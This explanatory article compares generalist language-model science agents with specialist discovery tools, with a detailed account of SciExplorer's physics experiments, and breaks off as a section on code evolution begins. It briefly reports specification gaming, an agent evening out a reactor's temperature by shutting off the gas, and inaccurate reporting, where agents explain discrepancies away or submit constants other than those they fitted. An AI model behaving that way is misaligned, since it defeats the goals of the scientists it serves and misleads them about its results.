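# Generalist AI scientists versus specialist discovery tools

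## Generalist agents, specialist tools and what a blueprint fixes

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to do parts of scientific research, such as proposing a hypothesis, choosing an experiment or fitting a law to data. Such programs date from the 1960s, and for most of their history people built each one for a single class of problem, such as working out molecular structures, searching for equations or, later, predicting the shapes of proteins. A newer approach, developed in the 2020s, gives a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a written description of a scientific problem and some general tools, above all the ability to write and run code. The model has to work out the rest. It is unsettled whether the newer approach can do as well as the older one, and the answer depends a good deal on how the two are compared.

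### The parts of a discovery task

Researchers compare generalist agents and specialist tools on discovery tasks that have four parts. The *problem description* sets out the system under study and the kind of answer wanted. The *simulator* is a program that stands in for that system and returns the result of any experiment the investigator chooses (a real laboratory can take its place). The *evaluator* automatically scores the proposed solution. The *budget* limits the number of experiments, the computing time or the money.

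In an invented example, a simulated chemical reactor runs hotter on one side than on the other, and its owners want to know why. The reactor is a tube full of catalyst with eight cooling channels around it. The investigator can run the simulator 200 times, each time choosing a gas mixture, a flow rate and a coolant temperature and getting back readings from twenty thermometers. The evaluator compares predicted with actual temperatures in 50 further runs. The investigator has to find the cause, which is that the catalyst is packed more densely on one side, so the reaction gives off more heat there.

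A *specialist tool* is software or a trained model that people built for one class of scientific problem. For the reactor it might be a fitting program. Engineers write down the heat balance of the tube and leave eight numbers unknown, the coolant flow in each channel. The program then finds the eight values that bring the calculated temperatures closest to the measured ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey of the field, treat this kind of work as a single minimisation. In simplified notation:

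$$\hat f = \underset{f \in F}{\arg\min}\; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

A scientist picks the class of models $F$, the $n$ pairs of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$, and the loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The computer picks only $\hat f$, the member of the class with the smallest average loss. In the reactor, $F$ contains every heat balance with some combination of eight coolant flows, but none of them includes the true cause. The program might therefore report that channel three runs at 60 percent of its proper flow, and the temperatures may fit rather well. A problem's *search space* is the set of solutions its formulation allows, and more computing can't find a solution outside it.

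The other two designs use a language model, which on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent through a *scaffold*, the code around the model that controls what input it receives, which tools it may call and what happens next. The scaffold sends the model the problem description and a list of tools. The model writes out some reasoning and then a request, such as a few lines of code that run the reactor at a higher flow. The scaffold executes the request, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back. The model reasons about the result and makes another request, and the loop continues until it submits an answer or the budget runs out. The model itself usually doesn't change during this process, and its findings about the reactor are kept in the accumulated text.

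Wei and colleagues have a formula for this too. The agent draws a series of actions from a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing what to do, that depends on a goal $\mathcal{G}$ and a set of tools:

$$\{a_0,\ldots,a_T\}\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\mathcal{G},\mathcal{T}_{\text{tools}})$$

No class of models appears in it. (The results that come back after each action don't appear either, though in practice every action after the first depends on them.)

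A *specialist agent* is a language-model agent with tools, prompts and a workflow that people designed for one domain. A *generalist agent* gets the problem description and general tools such as code execution, but no task-specific plan. SciExplorer, an agent that explores unknown simulated systems, is close to a pure generalist. On the reactor, the work divides as follows.

| Design | What people supply | What the system decides |
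|---|---|---|
| Specialist tool | A heat-balance equation with eight unknown coolant flows; the runs to fit; the error measure | The eight values |
| Specialist agent | A language model; a heat-balance solver; a checklist of faults from reactor engineers, with a test for each | The exact settings of each run, how to read the results, when to drop a suspect |
| Generalist agent | A language model; the problem description; access to the simulator; the ability to run code | The possible causes, the equations, the order of work, every run, when to stop |

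Sending hot, unreactive gas through the tube can show which of the two main possible causes is at fault, the cooling or the catalyst. This gas produces no reaction heat, so if one side still runs warm, the cooling is at fault. If the difference disappears, the catalyst is. The specialist agent makes this run because an engineer put it on the checklist, while the generalist agent has to think of it. The generalist might do so on its fifth run, or it might spend 150 runs varying the flow rate and then fit a flexible curve that predicts the temperatures well but doesn't explain them. The specialist tool can't identify the catalyst as the cause even if given the data, because none of its eight numbers describes the catalyst.

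### Blueprints and degrees of generality

A task's *blueprint* is everything that people fix in advance: the search space, the order of steps, the tools, the hints and the score. The generalist agent's blueprint fixes little, but people still chose the score and the three settings that the simulator accepts. If the list of gases doesn't include an unreactive one, the agent can't run the best experiment. A score that measures prediction error rewards a well-fitted curve as much as a correct diagnosis.

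Makers can also add to a blueprint gradually. If they add one sentence to the description saying that workers repacked the catalyst last month, the generalist agent has most of the answer, even though its tools are unchanged. If they add a heat-balance solver, it is halfway to being a specialist agent. "Generalist" is therefore one end of a scale, and judging a claim about what a generalist agent discovered requires an accurate account of what its makers told it.

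Generality is different from autonomy, which is how much a system does without human help. A robot that only tests yeast genes can run unattended, while a model that can discuss any science may need a person at every step. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades autonomy from 0 to 5 and wants generality and reliability reported separately. A level 1 system performs one bounded task, as the fitting program does. A level 3 system chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model, but people set the question and the range of possible experiments. The generalist agent on the reactor is at level 3. A level 5 system picks the important problems itself. A high level doesn't guarantee good science. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

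### From BACON to language-model agents

The specialist tradition begins with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from mass spectrometer readings. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon developed and described in a 1987 book, searched tables of numbers for laws, using simple rules of thumb to find a ratio, product or difference of measured quantities that stayed constant. Given the pressure and volume of a gas at fixed temperature, a program like this soon multiplies the two, finds that the product doesn't change, and has Boyle's law. In King's view, the rediscoveries mattered less than the demonstration that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit operations. BACON is also a clear example of a blueprint. People had chosen the quantities in the table, which is a good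 part of the work, and the program couldn't find a law that needed an operation outside its repertoire. Its descendants are known as symbolic regression.

Unlike BACON, which worked on existing data, Adam produced its own. King and colleagues described this "robot scientist", which studied gene function in yeast, in papers of 2004 and 2009. Adam represented background biology and competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through such cycles. Eve followed in 2015 and applied the same idea to early drug discovery, with less reasoning about explicit hypotheses and more statistical search. A model selected compounds, the robot tested them, and the results updated the model. Both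 machines automated the cycle from idea to experiment and back, but neither was general, because Adam's domain was narrow and highly structured and Eve depended on screening tests and targets that people had configured.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, ran no experiments. The first version led its field in 2018, but Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science programme, acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that it was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. A redesigned version reached atomic-level accuracy in 2020 at CASP, a blind test on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released. Its public database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.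 Kohli explains that the problem suited a dedicated model because the space of possible structures was vast, the goal was clear and measurable, and decades of laboratory work had produced plenty of structures to train on. Many scientific questions lack at least one of these conditions. The owners of the lopsided reactor, for example, have no large archive of similar cases to train a model on.

King reserves the term "AI scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments to test them, interprets the results and revises its beliefs. "A useful predictor is not automatically a scientist," King writes, with models like AlphaFold in mind. People give a predictor its problem, input and output formats, training data and measure of success. By King's definition, AlphaFold is an instrument, while Adam is a scientist even though its findings are far less famous. The definition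 favours Adam, which King built, but it is still useful because it separates the quality of a system's answers from its share of the research.

Language models then made that larger share much easier to attempt. Coscientist, in 2023, combined them with document search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry experiments, and ChemCrow connected a model to specialist chemical software. In *A Survey of AI Scientists*, Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025) review more than 50 systems and place the shift from single-stage modules to integrated workflows in 2024. They treat The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, as that year's milestone. They also find that most systems do well at only two or three of the six stages of research they define. Google's AI co-scientist, which appeared in 2025, is a group of agents that proposes biomedical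 hypotheses from the literature. In AlphaEvolve, from the same year, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. King concludes that, across this whole generation of systems, people still largely decide in advance the instruments, the language in which hypotheses are expressed, the objectives and the permitted actions.

### The bets of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team*, which relayed the report, the lab had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, and nearly a quarter had left the company. Kohli told the newspaper that DeepMind had organised its work around grand challenges for nine years, and that "the strategy has evolved" towards systems, built on Google's Gemini models, that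 assist scientists and automate parts of research.

The AlphaFold team's breakup is weak evidence that specialist tools are becoming obsolete, because the team had finished its job. The Decoder describes DeepMind as "now also" building generalist systems, and The Next Web mentions former AlphaFold staff who moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, which are all specialist subjects. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* adds that many of the moves were more than a year old and that the database and prediction server remain open. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told the magazine that DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could show clearly whether it had succeeded, and then did succeed. How proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to those changing shapes are still unsolved problems.

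The stated aims of the people in charge are better evidence. Kohli's essay contrasts "specialist models built for specific domains" with more general agents capable of open-ended exploration, and Kohli expects future systems to design their own experiments and seek out their own data. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August with several senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research and scientific discovery. In the same week, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind to concentrate on the future of artificial general intelligence.

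In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model specialised for biology and drug discovery, and in September it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model, on LABBench2, a set of research tasks such as searching the literature and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind did better on 6 of the 11 tasks, with the largest gain in designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment, and had no lead on the other five. In another test, on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of ten submissions from the model ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does. That result is impressive, but it compares the model's best of ten attempts with people, so it doesn't show how a dedicated RNA program would have done.

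The two bets also overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes an update that combines the coding and tool use of the general model GPT-5.5 with added strength in the life sciences, so the specialist model builds on a generalist one. OpenAI also offers a plugin that connects its models, including the general ones, to more than 50 biological databases and tools. Google's counterpart, Science Skills, draws on over 30 such resources, including the AlphaFold Database (Quartz, 2026). A generalist agent can therefore use the results of AlphaFold, a leading specialist tool, to look up a protein structure in the course of other work. In Google's internal test of Science Skills, an analysis of a rare genetic disease took minutes instead of hours, though this shows only that the work was faster.

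The case for generalist agents starts with the fact that few problems are like protein folding. Building a dedicated tool takes a team and often years, and the tool answers only one kind of question. An agent can take on a new question once someone writes a description of it. It also improves as its underlying model improves, and it can call a specialist tool when a good one exists.

Defenders of specialist designs reply that a blueprint contains knowledge. The engineer's checklist holds what people learned from earlier reactors, and an agent without it has to rediscover that knowledge within its budget or do without. Leaving things open also carries a risk. Kohli, an advocate of agents, reports a "specification problem", in which agents, as they grow more powerful, tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists held but never wrote down. For example, an agent told to even out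 the reactor's temperature could do it by shutting off the gas. Much of the disagreement is about a testable question, which is how much of a blueprint an agent can reconstruct from a description and a limited number of experiments.

### What "match" can mean

A claim that a generalist agent matches a specialist tool could be about any of three things.

*Equal score* means that the same evaluator gives both answers the same mark. This sense is the easiest to measure, but also the easiest to satisfy for the wrong reason, as when the reactor program wrongly identified channel three as the cause but still predicted the temperatures.

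*Equal cost* means that both reach the answer for the same total expense, and the result depends on which costs are counted. Suppose the fitting program took two engineers three months to build and now needs 20 runs per reactor, while the agent needs no building and 150 runs. The agent is cheaper for a single reactor, but probably not for a thousand. A large team spent years building AlphaFold, but that work is spread over 200 million proteins.

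*Equal trustworthiness* means that a user can rely on both answers to the same degree. This requires *validation*, which is checking a result against evidence that was not used to produce it, and some knowledge of how often the system fails and whether users can spot the failures. AlphaFold was validated this way at CASP. The fitting program consistently cannot detect catalyst faults, and anyone who reads its equation can see this limitation. A language-model agent can give different answers to the same question on different days, and King lists false statements, invented references and invalid reasoning among the failures of current systems. An engineer deciding whether to shut down and open the reactor might therefore reasonably prefer the fitting program, despite its worse score.

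## SciExplorer: a generalist agent explores unknown simulated systems

Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, built SciExplorer to see how far an agent can get "without any domain-specific blueprints". The agent experiments on a simulated physical system that it knows almost nothing about and is asked to write down the law the system follows. They tested it in three areas of physics: moving bodies, waves and quantum spins. They wrote the simulators themselves, so they can compare each answer with the true law.

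The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, and *Physical Review X* published the work in 2026. The original agent had a ready-made simulator for each area, into which it could enter a guessed law. In the revision, Nägele and Marquardt made the agent more general by removing these simulators, so it has to program its own. They also added a comparison with specialist tools.

### A method but no plan

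SciExplorer uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as its language model, with the same short, general instructions for every system. The model should act as a computational physicist, start with a plan and a long list of hypotheses, run at least five experiments that include extreme cases, and plot the results. At each step, it should assess which old hypotheses still fit and which new ones are worth considering. Before submitting a law, it should simulate that law from the same starting conditions as its experiments and compare the results.

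The agent has four tools, which run experiments, execute Python code, return plots as images, and save the final answer. It can save an answer only once. Everything the tools return goes into an external memory under labels the agent picks. A single trajectory can have 20,001 time points, far too many to include in the model's context, so the agent analyzes the data with code and views it in plots. It can take up to 100 steps.

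These instructions are a kind of blueprint, since they describe how a careful scientist works, but they contain no physics. The agent is told little else in advance. For example, one system is a damped double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, with some friction. The description reads "You are investigating a dynamical physical system", and the task is to find a model that reproduces the experiment tool's results. The tool's documentation adds that the system has two "generalized coordinates", the physics term for any numbers that specify a system's position. The agent isn't told that these are angles, and it reads nothing about pendulums, gravity or friction. It chooses starting values for the two coordinates and their velocities, up to five sets at a time, and the tool returns the resulting motion.

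From those numbers it has to work out a pair of equations. With both masses equal to 1, the one for the upper angle $\theta_1$ is

$$\ddot\theta_1 = -\frac{g\,[3\sin\theta_1 + \sin(\theta_1 - 2\theta_2)] + 2\sin\Delta\,(\dot\theta_2^2\, l_2 + \dot\theta_1^2\, l_1\cos\Delta)}{l_1(3 - \cos 2\Delta)} - \gamma\dot\theta_1$$

where $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_2$, $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the lengths of the two rods, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $\gamma$ the friction. Dots mark rates of change, so $\ddot\theta_1$ is an acceleration. In the best of five runs the agent found this form. Its rod lengths look badly wrong, at 3.233 and 1.597 where the simulator had 1.712 and 0.851. However, it also put gravity at 1.911 where the simulator had 1, and multiplying gravity and both lengths by the same number leaves the motion unchanged. Dividing by 1.911 gives lengths of 1.692 and 0.836, within 2 percent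 of the truth. The agent had the right law in different units.

People did make some important choices for the agent. The experiment tool uses the right coordinates, just as BACON's tables had the right columns, and for most systems those coordinates include everything relevant. The readings are also exact, except in tasks whose descriptions include a one-sentence warning about measurement noise. Noise is a serious problem here because the agent often estimates accelerations from differences between neighbouring velocities. At the default spacing of 0.001 time units, an error of 0.001 in one velocity reading becomes an error of 0.5 in the acceleration, so the agent has to smooth the data first or fit whole trajectories instead.

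### From first experiment to saved model

One of the wave explorations shows how the agent reasons when things go well. This account comes from GPT-5's summary of the log, so the numbers are more trustworthy than the tidy reasons given for each step. The agent learned that the system was a complex-valued field on 100 coupled nodes arranged in a ring. A complex value has a size and a phase, like the height of a wave and its position in the cycle. The agent first listed eight candidates, including the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics, ordinary diffusion, and the complex Ginzburg–Landau equation, which describes patterns that grow and then level off.

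It then ran six experiments. It started the ring from a uniform value, from zero everywhere, from a faint wave with one crest, from a strong wave with one crest, from a strong wave with ten crests, and from a single spike. Zero stayed zero, so nothing was driving the ring from outside. The total strength of the field changed over time, which ruled out the Schrödinger-type equations, since those conserve it. The faint wave grew and levelled off, which pure diffusion can't produce. The ten-crest wave died out quickly. Of the eight candidates, the simplest one left was the Ginzburg–Landau equation:

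$$\frac{d\phi_j}{dt} = (\mu + i\omega_0)\,\phi_j + (D + ia)(\phi_{j+1} - 2\phi_j + \phi_{j-1}) - (s + ib)\,|\phi_j|^2\phi_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the field at node $j$. The first term makes the field grow, the second couples each node to its two neighbours, and the third limits growth where the field is strong.

The agent got the constants one at a time, from experiments in which only one or two of them mattered. While the field is weak, the third term is negligible, and a pattern with $k$ crests grows at the rate $\mu - 4D\sin^2(\pi k/100)$. The spike contains all such patterns at once. Its uniform part ($k = 0$) grew at a rate of 0.198, which is $\mu$. Its ten-crest part shrank at a rate of 1.711, and $4\sin^2(\pi/10)$ is 0.382, so $D$ must be about $(0.198 + 1.711)/0.382 \approx 5.0$. The uniform field settled where the third term cancels the growth, at $|\phi|^2 = 0.500$, so $s = 0.198/0.500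 \approx 0.396$. With these values the strong one-crest wave should settle at a squared strength of 0.450, and the agent had measured 0.451. The agent got $\omega_0$, $a$ and $b$ from the speed at which the phases turned.

The agent programmed the equation and simulated its six experiments again. The total strength was accurate to within 1.4 percent in every case. It also simulated three initial conditions not used in the fitting: random phases, a four-crest wave and a localised bump. The errors were between 0.5 and 2.3 percent, and the agent saved the model. All the model's constants were within about 1 percent of the true values except $\omega_0$, which was −0.002 instead of zero.

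### Scoring a law with R²

To score the mechanical systems, Nägele and Marquardt draw 1,000 random combinations of position, velocity and time, and compare the accelerations under the true law with those under the agent's law. The measure is the coefficient of determination, $R^2$. If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the true values, $\bar x$ their mean and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ the predictions, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(x_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n - y_n)^2}{(x_1 - \bar x)^2 + \dots + (x_n - \bar x)^2}$$

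A perfect law scores 1. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Nägele and Marquardt count negative scores as 0 so that one very bad run doesn't dominate the average.

Suppose the true system is a pendulum, with acceleration $-\sin x$, and an agent proposes a plain spring, with acceleration $-x$. At the angles −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 (in radians), the true accelerations are 0.841, 0.479, −0.479 and −0.841, and the spring's are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The squared errors add up to 0.051. The true values have a mean of zero and their squares add up to 1.876, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.051/1.876 \approx 0.97$. At the angles −3, −2, 2 and 3, however, the squared errors add up to 18.7 and the squares of the true values to only 1.69, so $R^2$ is about −10. The spring law nearly passes for small swings but fails completely for large ones. A high $R^2$ therefore supports a law only over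 the range of conditions tested, which is why the agent's instructions require extreme cases.

The score is different for systems with hidden parts, because the agent may propose the wrong number of hidden bodies. For these systems, Nägele and Marquardt simulate 100 trajectories from random starts and compute $R^2$ on the visible part alone.

### Results in three areas of physics

The mechanical tests cover 19 systems, with five independent runs on each. Some examples, with the best run's answer beside the truth:

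| System | True acceleration | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | $-1.712\sin x - 0.043\dot x$ | $-1.719\sin x - 0.042\dot x$ |
| Duffing oscillator (a stiffening spring) | $-4.528x^3 - 1.625x - 0.043\dot x$ | $-4.512x^3 - 1.661x - 0.046\dot x - 0.007x^2\dot x$ |
| Spring with a rippled force | $-x - 4.8\cos 6x$ | $-x - 4.819\cos 6x + 0.001$ |
| Spring whose stiffness varies in time | $-(2.319 + 1.712\cos 1.551t)\,x - 0.3\dot x$ | $-2.242x + 0.004x^3 - 0.154\dot x$ |

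Going by Nägele and Marquardt's remarks on each answer, the best run found the true law for 12 of the 19 systems. These include two and three bodies under mutual gravity, and a body circling an invisible centre of attraction. For two more systems, including the Duffing oscillator, the agent's only error was to add tiny superfluous terms. For three linked oscillators, only one of which was visible, it gave a correct formula for the visible motion but no equations for the hidden parts. It missed the law for the remaining four systems.

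The agent did better on waves. It ran six times on each of 12 systems, and its best runs found the exact law for nine of them. For two others, it found the right equation plus some unnecessary terms. For the last, an artificial model with a sinusoidal restraint on the field, it proposed something quite different.

The quantum tests involve *spins*, tiny magnets that are the simplest quantum objects. The agent must find the Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy, which determines its behaviour. In some tasks the agent sets the spins in a chosen state and watches how they evolve. In others it measures the ground state, the state of lowest energy. Many of the Hamiltonians are standard models, such as the Ising chain, in which neighbouring spins influence each other along one axis, and the Heisenberg chain, in which they do so along all three.

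Measurements of the ground state can't determine the overall energy scale, because doubling every term in the energy leaves that state unchanged. For an Ising chain with a coupling of 1.5 and a field of 0.6, the agent reported 1 and 0.4, which have the same ratio. That answer is as good as the measurements allow, and it gets full marks because the evaluator compares ground states. The scale does affect how spins evolve in time, and the score for those tasks penalises errors in it.

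The most impressive quantum result involves a chain of ten spins, only two of which the agent could set and observe. In the first version of the paper, one attempt got the adjustable field right but the type of coupling wrong. In the revision, one run recovered the whole Hamiltonian. As part of that run, the agent compared an open chain with a closed ring and found that the open chain fitted the readings about 100,000 times more closely. However, on an arbitrary three-spin Hamiltonian with two visible spins, the agent produced an overcomplicated model with wrong constants.

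### Picking the best of several runs

Most of these figures describe the best of five or six runs. This selection is fair because a researcher doesn't need to know the true law to choose the best model. They can validate each model on new experiments and keep the one that predicts the results best.

Repeated runs can greatly raise the chance of success. If each of five independent runs succeeds with a probability of 40 percent, all five fail with a probability of $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$, so at least one succeeds about 92 percent of the time. Five runs require five times as much computing, plus the new experiments.

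That arithmetic assumes independent runs with the same 40 percent chance of success on every system. An agent that always solves two systems out of five and never solves the other three also averages 40 percent, but repeating its runs gains nothing. In SciExplorer's tests, repetition would help on some systems but not on others. For example, the first version of the paper reports that on a square grid of spins with adjustable coupling and field, the agent missed a factor of two in all six runs.

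The candidates must also predict different results for the new experiments. In the pendulum example, the spring model would pass any number of new tests with small swings.

Nägele and Marquardt also asked the agent to choose the best of its own runs for each mechanical system. When at least one run had found the true law, the agent reliably picked a correct one. When none had, it often chose a run that reproduced the general character of the motion over the one with the highest $R^2$. A physicist might well do the same, but this makes the agent's choice least dependable when all the candidates are wrong.

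### Four kinds of failure

The failures fall into four groups, and they differ in how easily a user would notice them.

*Superfluous terms* are the mildest kind of error. The extra term in the Duffing oscillator has a coefficient of 0.007 and hardly affects predictions, but it makes the law harder to interpret because a reader may look for a physical cause of a term that isn't in the real system.

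*Curve fitting in place of a law* is harder to judge. For a particle in a plane with a rippled force towards the centre, the agent's best answer correctly used a force that depends only on distance, but gave its strength as a table of numbers instead of a formula. The table follows the true force closely and scores well. For ten particles that attract one another with an exponentially fading force, the agent correctly modelled the force as acting between pairs, but used a power law instead of an exponential. In the strangest case, a particle moved under the gravity of a second, hidden one. The agent proposed that the particle flies in straight lines and bounces off five invisible walls, perhaps because a close pass between two bodies bends the path so sharply.

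*Ignored evidence* did more damage. In another run on the rippled force, the agent settled early on a simple damped spring. Its hypotheses included springs, drag, gravity and mild nonlinearity, but no ripples. One trajectory, started at the centre, showed a small, fast vibration that no simple spring could produce, a sign that the particle had caught in a dip of the force field away from the centre. The agent noticed the vibration, called it the only systematic discrepancy, and submitted the spring anyway, with a friction term that the true system doesn't have. It had also seen that its formula fit the accelerations poorly, and attributed this to numerical noise. But the data came from an exact simulator at very fine time steps, so the missing ripple was almost certainly the cause. The agent seems to have made a similar oversight with the time-varying spring in the table. Starting the same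 motion at two different times, which the experiment tool allows, would have exposed the time dependence.

*Misstated answers* are the last group. On the square grid of spins, the agent found the right kind of coupling but got the factor of two wrong and treated opposite edges as joined. In two early runs on a Heisenberg chain, it had the correct model but made a formal error when stating it. Running the submitted code immediately reveals a mistake in the final statement. An error that every run repeats is more dangerous, because agreement between runs looks like confirmation.

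### Which parts of the agent matter

Nägele and Marquardt ran ablations on two of the mechanical systems, a damped oscillator with a periodic push and the particle in off-centre gravity. Without the coding tool, the agent sometimes found the right form of the law but never accurate constants. For the gravity system, plotting and being able to run more than one experiment were particularly important. Replacing the scientific instructions with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" seemed to lower the score on both systems, so the general method in those instructions contributes something.

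In the most drastic test, GPT-5 had no tools and was given plots of ten trajectories from random starts. It couldn't identify an accurate law. Nägele and Marquardt treat this as evidence that tool access helps, but the test removed both the tools and the model's choice of experiments. Testing an agent with full tools but randomly chosen experiments would have separated the two effects.

The choice of language model mattered more than most of the tools. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold, the agent failed to recover either law. The smaller GPT-5 mini succeeded once in five attempts on each system, and GPT-5 nano never did. Three openly available models struggled even with the easiest mechanical tasks. One of them, Qwen3, sometimes ran a correct fit and then submitted different constants. Most of SciExplorer's ability therefore comes from the model, and a laboratory that uses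 it depends on a commercial product that its supplier may change or withdraw.

### The comparison with symbolic regression

The specialist tools for this job belong to *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression starts from a formula and finds the constants, whereas symbolic regression has to find the formula too. SINDy, a method from 2016, makes the search manageable by asking the user for a *library* of terms that might appear. For one coordinate it might be

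$$\ddot x = c_1 + c_2 x + c_3 x^2 + c_4 x^3 + c_5 \dot x + \dots$$

SINDy then chooses the coefficients that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, $\alpha(|c_1| + |c_2| + \dots)$. The penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so most coefficients drop to zero and a short formula remains. Given good data from the Duffing oscillator, an ideal run would keep $x$, $x^3$ and $\dot x$ and discard every other term in the library, which is SINDy's search space.

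PDE-FIND extends the method to fields that vary in space as well as time. AI Feynman 2, which needs no library, trains a neural network on the data and uses the network to look for symmetries and other regularities that let it split a hard formula into several easier ones.

Nägele and Marquardt ran all three against the best of SciExplorer's five runs per system:

| Tool | What they supplied | Outcome |
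|---|---|---|
| SINDy | Ten random trajectories of 20,001 points; a polynomial library and one with sines and cosines added; the best of three penalties | Much faster, but accurate on only a small subset of the mechanical systems |
| AI Feynman 2 | The exact accelerations at 200,010 points; the better of two attempts | Similar running time; accurate only on the simplest mechanical systems |
| PDE-FIND | Trajectories from four starts; a general library and an exact one; 15 combinations of settings | Tens of seconds per run; frequent poor fits and too many terms on the wave systems |

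The comparison gives the specialist tools several advantages. For the driven oscillators, SINDy's larger library included the exact frequency of the driving force, which the agent had to discover. AI Feynman 2 received accelerations computed from the true law, so they had no estimation error. One of PDE-FIND's libraries contained only the functions needed for the system at hand, and knowing those functions is most of the answer. SINDy still missed some systems whose true law its library could express, so a limited search space doesn't explain all of its failures.

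In other respects the comparison favours the agent. It chose its own experiments and often ran more of them. Its failed run on the rippled force used 25 trajectories, against SINDy's ten, and its successful wave run used nine starting conditions, against PDE-FIND's four. An agent that suspects friction can collect data in which friction is easy to see, while the tools could use only the data they were given. Nobody ran SINDy on the agent's data or gave the agent SINDy's ten random trajectories, and either test would show how much of the agent's lead comes from better data. Nägele and Marquardt also did not try any symbolic regression program newer than PDE-FIND, from 2017, and AI Feynman 2, from 2020.

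Nägele and Marquardt also used SINDy differently from how an expert would. They fixed two libraries in advance for all the mechanical systems, whereas an expert would plot the motion, guess what kind of force is at work and write a small library to match. They accept this, and say they don't claim that SINDy can't find the right laws with suitable settings and a reduced library.

The agent often wrote its own sparse regression of the SINDy type. For the particle in off-centre gravity, it first searched for the point towards which the accelerations were directed, then fitted a short list of gravity-like terms around that point. SINDy could not solve this system because neither of its libraries contained an inverse-square force around an unknown centre, but much the same mathematics worked once the agent had chosen the terms.

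The comparison is therefore mainly between two ways of setting up symbolic regression, with a list that people wrote beforehand or by an agent that has looked at the data, rather than between a language model and symbolic regression. The agent's setup scored clearly better on these systems. No skilled person using SINDy took part, so the results don't establish that the agent would beat one.

An exploration takes between a few minutes and about an hour and a half, mostly spent waiting for the language model, and costs about two dollars on average. SINDy costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to choose the library, and an hour of a physicist's time costs more than the roughly ten dollars for five explorations. SINDy is therefore probably cheaper only when one library serves many systems.

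### Limits of the evidence

The agent could recover the laws exactly because all the test systems obey compact formulas. Many real systems don't, and a turbulent fluid or a living cell may have no law short enough to find this way. The laws were also mostly familiar. The agent's opening hypotheses cover standard textbook physics, and Nägele and Marquardt report that systems far from any known model were particularly hard. They conclude that the agent relies on its broad knowledge. That is a strength in a laboratory, where most systems resemble known ones, but it leaves open whether the agent can discover a law or only recognise one. Benchmarks with invented physics, such as *DiscoverPhysics*, test this directly.

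The experiments were also simulations, in which the relevant quantities were already chosen and no equipment could break or drift. Nägele and Marquardt argue that moving to real apparatus is a short step wherever software already controls the experiment. In July 2026, Marquardt (2026) previewed Safe Lab Agents, a system for that purpose.

SciExplorer would probably do better today, because GPT-5 is no longer among the best models for physics. In the spring of 2026, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* reported a score of 30.6 percent for GPT-5.5 Pro on the physics benchmark CritPt, just behind a team of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, Marquardt described a newer model, Claude Fable, correcting the mistakes that Claude Opus had made a few weeks earlier in a long calculation, including an error in the numerical check that had hidden another mistake. SciExplorer's results varied a lot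 between models in 2025, so some of its failures may no longer occur with newer ones.

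## Searching for programs against a score: ERA and the simple baselines

SciExplorer had to commit to a law without knowing how well it would score. In many other research tasks, an evaluator can score any proposed solution within seconds or minutes, so a system can propose a solution, check its score, revise it and try again, thousands of times if necessary. Google built ERA to work this way and has compared it with specialist software in six fields.

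### The evolutionary loop

Circle packing is a standard example. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A solution consists of 78 numbers, a centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and a radius $r_i$ for each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that, for every pair,

$$\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}\;\ge\; r_i+r_j$$

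and then adds up the radii. Twenty-five equal circles in a five-by-five grid have a radius of 0.1 each, which makes 2.5. A 26th circle with a radius of 0.041 fits into a gap between four of them, for a total of 2.541. The best known packings reach about 2.636.

The language model doesn't usually write the 78 numbers itself. It writes a program that produces them, for example by starting from a grid and repeatedly shifting and growing the circles. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, use the name *code evolution* for systems that improve such programs in a loop:

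1. People write the evaluator, a prompt that describes the problem, and usually a starting program.
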